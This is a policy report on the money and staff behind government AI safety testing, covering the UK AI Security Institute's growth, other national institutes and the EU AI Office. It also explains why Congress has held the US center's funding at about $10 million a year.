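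After the primaries the industry became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that most of the network's safer choices won and that Brockman had backed out of giving another $25 million.

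Public First had mixed results too. Several Republicans it supported lost, while its Democratic candidates did better, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so neither record is much evidence of what the money achieved.

The networks were fighting mainly over whether national rules should replace state laws, not over the center's budget. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, enough to worry a legislator considering sponsoring a strict new rule. It is less clear that the network would punish anyone for funding the center. OpenAI, whose president helped finance the network, had asked Congress in June for more money for testing.

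### What legislators do when they learn their voters' views

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether legislators vote differently once they know what their constituents think. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature was due to meet in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

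This is encouraging for advocates because the votes were about public money. It suggests that some legislators depart from public opinion because they do not know what it is, and will follow it if someone tells them.

But it covered a single session in a small state. Legislators there, like New Hampshire's, had little staff and probably learned more from a district poll than members of Congress would. The governor had also made specific proposals that residents could form an opinion on and legislators soon had to vote on. Members of Congress rarely vote on the center's allocation by itself, so a senator who learned that most of her state wanted a bigger center might never get to act on it.

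Advocates could still commission district polls about the center, but the answers would be hard to interpret because many respondents would be hearing of it for the first time, and their opinion would depend on how the pollster described it. "Should the government test dangerous AI systems?" would probably attract more support than "Should NIST move $16 million from other research to AI testing?", although both could describe the same decision.

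### Can worry make spending safe?

Voters' worry about AI may help the center even if they have never heard of it. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "permissive consensus" for broad public agreement that leaves officials free to act without forcing them to. On this view, an appropriator who already wants to expand the center can do so without fear of losing votes.

Several points support this view. The sums are small by federal standards. Even IFP's upper estimate of $84 million a year is under 7 percent of NIST's research account. Concern about AI also crosses party lines, though the share of voters who told Pew that AI was very important to their vote was higher among those who preferred Democratic candidates (54 percent) than among those who preferred Republicans (34 percent). The center's obscurity may even help, because an opponent would struggle to build an attack ad around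 a few million dollars for model testing.

But about half of adults were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and the center's appropriation has not grown since. Public worry may remove one reason for appropriators to refuse an increase, but it gives them no reason to expect that granting one will win votes. Worry therefore probably matters most when someone with power over the budget already wants to spend more. The president's request for $27 million is a better opportunity for it to have an effect than another poll about AI in general.

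### What the new Congress has signaled

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 votes in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Survey researchers argued in Talking Points Memo that public opposition to data centers gives the party an electoral incentive to regulate AI. So far, Democratic leaders have mostly promised investigations and rules.

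Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI. Lau and colleagues reported that her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Some Democrats have proposed a special committee on AI, but incoming committee chairs have lobbied against one in the House to protect their authority.

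The most direct response to the year's incidents is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members that began work on 19 November 2026. Its founders cited the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic. The three co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, called the Republican presence notable because the White House opposes AI regulation.

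*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists the founders' five aims: promoting safety bills, arranging briefings soon after an incident, helping congressional offices find experts, raising public awareness and shaping federal policy. None mentions appropriations or the staffing of the US center. A caucus cannot spend money, but its members, who include Jay Obernolte, could ask the appropriators for a larger allocation.

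In an earlier letter, sent in September, Beyer, Obernolte and eight other House members also focused on rules, asking House leaders to take up bills on AI "oversight, security, and transparency", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists the CREATE AI Act among those bills. That act does concern resources, since it would set up a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. But it is an authorization and would not pay for testers at the center.

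New rules could eventually lead to more jobs. Lau and colleagues described a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would let the government halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Officials would need specialists to test the models in order to use that power sensibly, and the US center would be an obvious place to employ them. But Congress could assign the work without paying for it.

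The new majorities may have to decide about money sooner than that. If the outgoing Congress extends the current stopgap law into the new year instead of passing a full appropriation, the incoming Congress will decide whether the center gets the $27 million.

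## Did the 2023 Bletchley summit create staffed institutes?

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the government launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the institute a week earlier, although The Star describes him as announcing it at the summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that already had £100 million before he announced the summit. Other governments founded institutes over the next two years, but how many people they hired is much less clear.

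### What Britain decided, and when

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 24 April | Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announce £100 million for the taskforce |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street |
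| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit |
| 18 June | The government appoints Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce |
| 7 September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place and the institute launches |

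According to RUSI's *How Refreshing?*, the government announced the taskforce on 13 March in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of defense and foreign policy. The pause letter came out nine days later, so it cannot have prompted the taskforce. The Budget on 15 March included around £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research, nine times what the taskforce would get.

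The £100 million was announced about a month after the letter, though the Treasury may well have agreed to it earlier. Ministers justified it mostly on economic grounds. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and buy AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. The announcement cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. Ministers also spoke of safety, but mainly as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to use AI.

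By June the same £100 million had a different main purpose. Hogarth's "key focus" would be safety research in the run-up to the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government added no money when it appointed him, so alarm about AI seems to have changed the taskforce's purpose but not its funding.

It is hard to say whose alarm mattered most, because the two open letters and the Downing Street meeting all fell within about ten weeks. Sunak told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the heads of three AI companies described AI's abilities as accelerating, and that "the pace of development was surprising even to them". They told him this in a private briefing, which is a different kind of influence from public worry. He was also recalling the briefing three years later.

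The broader claim that attention to AI produced the money is easier to defend. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Donelan called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). But much of that attention was excitement about what AI could do for the economy, and it led to far more money for computing than for safety.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

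When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate in April to join the department. The table shows funding and technical staff from then on, by British financial year, which starts in April.

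| Financial year | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | An initial £100 million, for more than safety research and with no yearly breakdown | 1 in June 2023, 23 by early February 2024 |
| 2024/25 | No verified figure | More than 30 in May 2024 |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | No verified figure |
| 2026/27 | £60 million planned | More than 100 by June 2026 |

Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave the count of 23 and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30 in May. It is unclear whether the institute met its target. *Our First Year*, published in November by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models but gave no headcount. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) described a growing team, again without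 a number. The count of more than 100 comes from the institute's web page.

In the early months Hogarth preferred to count his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 to 50 in his first 11 weeks and reached 150 by 30 October. This measure gives more weight to senior hires, but it shows the pace of hiring. The team added 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the summit and only 18 between November and January, when two of its better-known academics and advisers also stepped back.

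The summit therefore seems to have served as a deadline for hiring. In September, Hogarth appealed for technical experts to apply because the summit was only eight weeks away, and the researchers he hired had to have demonstrations ready for its first day.

Most of the growth came later. The institute added about 70 technical staff between May 2024 and June 2026, after Sunak had left office and while press interest in Bletchley was fading. A steady budget probably contributed more to this later growth than the summit did.

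### How the institute recruited

Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government his hardest challenge. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023). According to The Star, institute staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), far above ordinary civil service pay for similar grades. But many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

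Hogarth gave up more than most when he sold his early investment in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A government that needs its senior advisers to make such sacrifices will have few candidates.

Some early recruits did not have to leave their jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped for about six months before returning to academic work. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, lent its two founders on secondment.

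The taskforce also relied on outside groups. It had 11 partner organizations by the end of October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. The partners included ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the security firm Trail of Bits. The number of technical employees therefore understates how many people worked on the first tests.

Well-known researchers helped attract others. Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the advisory board in September 2023. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US center. Jade Leung came from OpenAI that October. In July, a potential recruit had told Hogarth that he might hire some good people, but the recruit doubted he would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research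 director in early 2024, and when Hogarth announced the hire, he invited other researchers to apply to work with Irving.

Researchers also need powerful computers and access to models. The taskforce aimed to give its staff the same resources they would have at a leading company. The institute later got priority access to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded network of supercomputers. By mid-2026 it was advertising priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, separate from its budget of £60 million a year. A government that matched this budget but had no public supercomputers would have a weaker institute.

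Access to unreleased models may be an even bigger attraction, because researchers at most universities cannot get it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the taskforce early or priority access in June 2023. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Even so, companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

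Support from the prime minister's office made all of this easier. The government modeled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and Hogarth reported directly to both Sunak and the technology secretary. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The taskforce still had to follow the same Treasury controls as the rest of DSIT, so its speed came more from influential people than from a spending exemption.

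### Whether the promise of money lasted

When the institute launched, DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement". The founding paper did not give the amount, so the promise is hard to check. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research, while DSIT kept the projects on using AI in public services and building national capabilities.

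After Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, the institute's survival depended on a Labour government that had not created it. Labour kept the institute and planned to define its role in an act of Parliament, which Ilott and Leung called critical to its power and independence. Parliament had still not passed such an act in July 2026, when Labour's second prime minister in two years moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

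On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The founding paper had also listed bias and discrimination among the institute's early testing priorities. The narrower remit does not seem to have held back hiring, and it may have made the institute easier to defend to a Treasury looking for savings.

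In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government gave the institute £240 million over four years. The money was part of a £2 billion package for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a program to expand the development and use of AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. As in April 2023, the institute's funding came with a larger sum meant to help the economy. This may be a more dependable way to pay for testing than a separate request, because ministers who care mostly about growth have a reason to support the whole package.

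The £240 million covers the years to March 2030, so Labour broadly kept Sunak's promise to fund the institute for the rest of the decade. But the yearly sum was flat, and slightly lower than before, while models became more numerous and harder to test.

### Institutes in other countries

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quoted launch-day statements from Canada and Japan welcoming the British institute, and a more cautious one from Germany, which was "interestedly taking notice". Singapore went further and agreed to develop testing tools with Britain. In these statements, none of the four governments promised money or posts for an institute of its own.

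A year later Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalent bodies in an international network of AI safety institutes, which was soon to hold its first meeting. But a government could belong to the network without having a working institute. Australia was a founding member and did not open one until 2026. South Korea launched its institute a week after the first meeting. In May 2024 Britain announced a partnership with Canada's institute, including possible secondments, six months before Canada launched it.

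| Country | Start | Money promised |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Launched 14 February 2024 | No verified figure |
| Singapore | Chose an existing university center as its institute in May 2024 | S$50 million, promised to that center in 2022 |
| Canada | Launched 12 November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | Launched 27 November 2024 | No verified figure |
| India | Announced 30 January 2025 | No verified figure |
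| Australia | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | A$29.9 million |

The table has no column for staff because this report has no verified technical headcount for any of the six institutes. Some may well publish one, and a missing figure does not mean an institute has no staff. But without headcounts, the number of institutes is poor evidence of how many testers the summits produced.

The way governments set up their institutes also makes new hiring hard to measure. Japan placed its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was funded before ChatGPT was released. India planned to spread the work across universities and other partners. In each case, some of the institute's staff probably had related jobs already.

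France did something similar in January 2025, days before it hosted the third summit in Paris. It grouped four existing public bodies under the name of a national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity. This kind of arrangement may help the specialists work together better, but a minister can announce it at a summit without hiring anyone.

Canada made a clearer financial commitment than most. Its C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget. Even if Canada spent all of it on technical staff, it could not afford a team as large as the British institute's at similar pay.

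Summits mattered for the timing. South Korea launched its institute six months after hosting the second summit, in Seoul, and members of the British institute had visited twice early that year to help prepare for it. Personal contact mattered more in Australia. Leung went there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Olivia Shen, a University of Sydney researcher who helped organize the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others.

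### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, less than three months after Bletchley, but it would have needed to staff the office even without the summit. The EU was about to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, and somebody had to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers under them followed a year later.

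In May 2024 the European Commission said it planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, including technologists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. It formed the office largely from an existing directorate. The planned total therefore cannot be compared with Britain's 100 technical staff, many of whom the government recruited from outside.

It is not known whether the office has grown more steadily than the UK institute. Finding out would require yearly counts of the office's technical staff, separate from its lawyers and from officials who transferred from other work, and no verified series of those counts exists.

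A law should help, because an official who asks for more posts can point to duties that the Commission must carry out, whatever the public is worried about that year. A future commissioner cannot abolish those duties without persuading the European Parliament and national governments to change the law. The British institute has no comparable protection.

A legal duty probably protects an office from closure better than from understaffing. The AI Act does not say how many people the EU's AI Office must employ, and the Commission has to pay them from a budget that EU governments agree years in advance. The Commission's pay scales also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. The office can therefore meet its legal duties on paper with too few specialists to examine the models thoroughly.

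### The summit and the people behind it

Hogarth gave the summit much of the credit for the institute. In his February 2024 report, he listed two important outcomes of Bletchley. Nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their models before and after release, and Sunak and Donelan had decided to turn the taskforce into a long-term institute.

Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the UK institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. Discussions at Bletchley therefore cannot have persuaded him to create it. Preparing for the summit could have, since a prime minister about to host world leaders wants something substantial to announce.

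The case that individual people were responsible for the institute rests on events before the summit. Donelan recruited Rajkumar in April, and Hogarth credited Rajkumar with influencing many of the government's decisions on AI safety. Sunak backed the taskforce, gave its chair direct access to him and released a senior member of his own staff to run it. Most of the evidence comes from Hogarth, though, who had good reason to praise the colleagues and ministers he depended on.

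Sunak called the summit, so the summit and the prime minister are not separate causes. Other governments' responses to it can still be compared. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, but a year later the international network of AI safety institutes had only ten members, some without a working institute. A summit alone does not seem to be enough to create staffed institutes, even where governments publicly accept the problem.

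Sunak's support alone does not explain the British institute either, since its technical staff more than tripled after May 2024, mostly under a different party. By then it had recruited respected researchers, secured access to unreleased models and become an example for other countries, which made it harder to close. Leung had also become the prime minister's AI adviser while remaining the institute's chief technology officer, so the institute still had direct access to the prime minister's office.

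Most likely, a small group around Sunak created the institute, and the summit helped them hire quickly, win the companies' cooperation and make the institute harder for a successor to abandon. The United States is a useful comparison because it announced its own institute in the same week. American companies had made most of the models that both institutes wanted to test, but the US institute's appropriation settled at about $10 million a year.

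## Why has the US center stayed at about $10 million a year?

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Britain's taskforce already had £100 million, but the American institute started with no money of its own. Four months later, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute from the budget for NIST's existing work.

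That limit has not changed since, for a different reason each year. In fiscal 2024 NIST's research budget was shrinking. In 2025 Congress passed only stopgap funding. In 2026 the House and Senate committees proposed different sums for the center, and Congress chose the House's figure, again $10 million.

The staff figures in the table come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. They cover all of NIST's work on AI, because there is no official headcount for the center alone. Transformer estimates that the center has less than a third of the UK institute's staff, which would mean roughly 30 people.

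| Fiscal year | President's request | House position | Senate position | Final figure for the center | Staff on all NIST AI work (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, as the institute did not exist yet | None | None | Up to $10 million | No verified figure |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work, including the institute | No verified figure | No verified figure | Up to $10 million | 67 |
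| 2026 | No verified figure | Up to $10 million | $6 million | Up to $10 million | 82, planned |
| 2027 | $27 million | No verified figure | No verified figure | Undecided in late November 2026 | 111, requested |

### An institute without a law

Two days before the announcement, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. The institute was to do much of NIST's share of that work. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but the order cannot provide money, and the next president can revoke it. The White House had sent Congress its 2024 budget request months before the announcement, so the request included no money for the institute.

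Congress cut funding for NIST's own research programs from $890 million to $857 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024). NIST planned to keep quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and many smaller programs at their 2023 levels, in line with the appropriations act and its accompanying statements. The institute's $10 million had to come from the remainder.

Some legislators who wanted NIST to work on AI were also wary of letting its new institute hand out grants. In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside AI safety research through the institute. They questioned the quality of research in the field and asked whether NIST would choose recipients through open competition and scientific review. The letter probably had little effect on the budget, since the committee does not appropriate money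 and, the following year, approved a bill to authorize the institute.

### The year without a decision

Biden's request for fiscal 2025 included the extra $47.7 million that the 2024 coalition letter supported. The Center for AI Policy welcomed this as $50 million for the institute in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), but the money was for all of NIST's AI work. In May 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

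Congress never voted on that increase. In summer 2024, the Senate's figures for the science agencies were generally higher than the House's but lower than Biden's, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). The two chambers' proposals for NIST were still far apart in January 2025, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). Two months later, Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year instead of a full appropriation. The resolution again gave the institute, then in its second year, a start-up budget. It also extended the 2024 cut to NIST's total budget, which Public Knowledge (2025) and other groups put at more than 10 percent.

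### A new president and the same ceiling

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, in January 2025. No law had established the institute, so it could have disappeared that same week, but the Commerce Department kept it. In June, Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its mandate toward national security and foreign models. Officials said the change reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

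The administration treated NIST as a whole much less favorably. For fiscal 2026 it sought to cut the agency's budget by $325 million, but a House subcommittee proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported.

The two appropriations committees wanted different things from the center. In *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate committee gave it $6 million, told NIST to prioritize testing for capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and encouraged NIST to work toward testing the most capable models before release. In *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the House committee offered up to $10 million, mainly for comparing Chinese models with American ones.

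The House's $10 million was a ceiling, while the Senate's $6 million was a definite sum, so the $4 million difference doesn't show that rivalry with China attracts more funding than fear of catastrophe. Congress's final statement combined the House's ceiling with the Senate's broader description of the work.

The House committee also wanted NIST to report, within 90 days of the act, on the staff and resources the center would need to test Chinese models. That report would have been a useful start on the estimate that Representative Obernolte said nobody had when he withdrew his $100 million amendment the following June.

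The president's request for fiscal 2027 is the first sign of a change. NIST planned to use $11 million of the requested $16 million increase for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. IFP notes that the administration wrote the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so alarm about that model does not explain it. The change of president does not seem to have kept the center small, since its funding ceiling was the same under both presidents and the second eventually asked for more.

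### Where NIST's increase went

NIST's total budget rose by $690 million in 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, while the center's funding ceiling stayed the same. Nearly all of the increase was earmarks, which is money for projects that individual members of Congress choose, often in their own states. NIST mostly passes this money on to outside organizations. The table's figures come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

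| Part of NIST's budget | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked research projects | 0 | $405.3 million | +$405.3 million |
| Earmarked construction projects | 0 | $257.9 million | +$257.9 million |
| NIST's own buildings | $87.8 million | $128.0 million | +$40.2 million |
| Manufacturing programs | $212.0 million | $212.0 million | 0 |
| NIST's laboratory programs | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | –$13.3 million |

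Without earmarks, NIST's budget grew by only about 2 percent. The American Institute of Physics' *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026) excludes earmarks from most of its charts. Anyone who cites the $1.85 billion as evidence that Congress is investing in AI testing should leave them out too.

The House had gone further in its own version for 2026. Without the $271.6 million in research projects that the House added, the research account would have held about $708 million, almost exactly what the president had requested and $149 million less than the year before. The House rejected the president's cut to NIST's total but would have accepted the cut to the laboratories.

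Earmarks are probably not the main reason for the center's small budget. Congress funded none in 2025, and the center still got no more than $10 million. But the 2026 earmarks, which totaled $663 million, show that money was available to people who asked for it effectively. Congress could have raised the center's budget to $27 million by cutting them by less than 3 percent. A new laboratory that a member can announce in her district is more visible to voters than an AI evaluation.

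### Competition inside NIST

More money for the center could also come from other NIST programs, as the president proposed in his 2027 request. AI is the only NIST research program he wanted to increase. He proposed cutting basic measurement research by $52.9 million, quantum science by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. Researchers in these fields have supporters in Congress too, and companies rely on NIST's measurements to calibrate equipment.

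The House's draft for 2027 leaves even less room. Gates and Szakal put its laboratory funding at $725.4 million, slightly below the president's request, plus another $274.6 million in earmarks. Even if the House agreed to $27 million for the center, NIST's other laboratories would lose more than $100 million.

NIST's director could move money to the center without waiting for a new appropriation, and IFP considers most of the research account flexible enough for that. But moving the money would be politically harder than this flexibility suggests. In its 2026 report, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for 30 days' notice before an agency moves more than $500,000, or 5 percent of a program if that is less. $500,000 would pay the salaries of about three researchers. The committee also named dozens of programs it wanted NIST to protect, including one on a mineral that makes concrete foundations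 crumble. A director who doubled the center's budget this way would have to explain to several senators why the money came from their programs.

### Staff and leadership

The center's staff was at risk in early 2025 even though its funding was not. According to press reports that February, NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees on probation, the early period of federal employment when workers have the least job protection. The center was a year old, so many of its staff would have been on probation. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. NIST dismissed far fewer than 500 people, but the threat gave researchers with offers from AI companies good reason to accept them.

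NIST's budget submission suggests that AI was spared the worst of the cuts. Posts in the research account fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while posts for AI rose from 81 to 93. But in 2025 the agency committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million it had for AI, leaving about a quarter unused that year. NIST does not say why. The federal hiring freeze is a likely cause, and NIST may also have held money back while its future was uncertain. The center may have spent its full share, but an extra $10 million probably would not have added many more testers in 2025.

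Leadership became a problem again in April 2026, when the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned to at a handful of companies, so ruling out alumni of one noticeably reduces the number of candidates. Chris Fall has led the center since.

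Other decisions that spring probably made the work less attractive. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Yet NIST had told Congress that the larger budget would pay for eight published testing reports in 2027, compared with four otherwise. If the ban lasts, NIST will miss its target under either budget.

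### What federal pay can buy

Under NIST's plan, the $16 million increase would pay for 34 new posts, 29 of them technical, including five for scientists who evaluate AI systems and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. The agency expected to need time to fill them, so it counted them as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Salaries and benefits would take only about $5.1 million. The rest would go mainly to outside contracts, communications and equipment.

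The budgeted salaries for technical staff are $143,913 and $169,279. IFP assumed $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and thought senior researchers would need special authorities that allow higher pay. At any of these salaries, a candidate from a leading AI company would usually take a large pay cut.

But pay limits do not explain why the center is so much smaller than its British counterpart. The UK institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 (also about $195,000) and has recruited more than 100 technical people. It has had the money for more posts and, until the July 2026 reorganization, steadier political support. The American center has also attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, so public salaries do not rule out such hires, though they probably become a bigger obstacle as the staff grows.

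Short "tours of duty", as Kratsios calls them, are one way to recruit researchers despite lower pay. A researcher who would refuse a lower salary for a decade may accept it for a year or two, and she brings recent knowledge of how companies build models. But the center would have to replace her soon after she had learned how the government works, and she may test a model made by the company she hopes to join next. IFP lists temporary assignments and staff on loan from other agencies among the ways to cope with a small budget, but considers these measures too piecemeal even for a limited version of the center.

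The center's extra money is also temporary, so a manager cannot safely use it for permanent jobs. The $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. If the appropriation stays at $10 million and nothing replaces the loan, the center will have a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

### The June 2026 vote

In the last week of June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would establish the center in law, so a president could no longer abolish it by withdrawing an order. Transformer suggested that this stability might help the center recruit. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032.

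A $20 million authorization would not prevent Congress from appropriating more, since Congress has funded the center for three years without any authorization. House rules allow members to object to spending above an authorized level, but the House often waives those rules. But $20 million is less than the $27 million the president had already requested, and an appropriator looking for savings could cite the lower figure as the judgment of the committee that knows the center best.

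Obernolte may have had a procedural reason for withdrawing his $100 million amendment, besides the uncertainty about the right amount. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and the center's ceiling was $20 million. Chairman Babin seemed to allude to such a problem when he told members to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", as Roll Call reported. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee's record lists them as withdrawn. In both accounts, the committee did not vote on the $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, according to FedScoop.

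Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on "critical technical experts". It may have mattered as much as the amendment on money, because if the limit stays, Congress could give the center five times as much money and still restrict the hiring it was meant for.

Lofgren withdrew a third amendment, which covered appropriations and the reimbursement of loans. Reimbursement is a concern if the center has to repay the Technology Modernization Fund out of later budgets, because that would leave less money for testing.

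The committee did approve amendments by voice vote that gave the center three more subjects to work on: standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI that does AI research. These are sensible subjects for a testing body, but the committee added them on the same day it put off every proposal for more money or staff.

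The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced the latest version on 26 February 2026. It too would establish the center in law, and it deals more directly with recruitment by expanding the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk. It would also require audits of temporary fellows, which might ease worries about outside influence but could make short assignments harder to arrange. Neither bill had passed its chamber by the end of June.

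### Should NIST test models at all?

Some skeptics think the center should stay small because NIST's strength is standards. At a House hearing in early 2026, Kratsios supported writing the center into law but wanted it to focus "on what NIST is really good at", according to MeriTalk. On this view, NIST should work out how to measure an AI system and publish the method, as it does for other technologies, and companies should run the tests. Companies have the computers, the staff and full access to their own models, and can test them during training, while the center depends on companies for access.

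This view has some merit. IFP, which wants a much larger center, agrees that industry already excels at measuring general capabilities and would assign few government staff to it. But a company that has spent billions on a model has an interest in finding it safe enough to sell. Officials also need answers that no single company can give, such as how far behind Chinese developers are or whether a foreign model contains a hidden backdoor. And it is hard to write a good standard for a test without running the test. Obernolte told the same hearing that the center's evaluations were essential for the agencies that regulate particular industries. Kratsios may not disagree much, since the administration's request for 2027 puts most of the new money into testing.

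Some members of the House committee have discussed moving the center and its testing from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), Transformer reported. Energy has supercomputers, nuclear expertise and experience with classified work. Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with a finding that a profitable model is dangerous.

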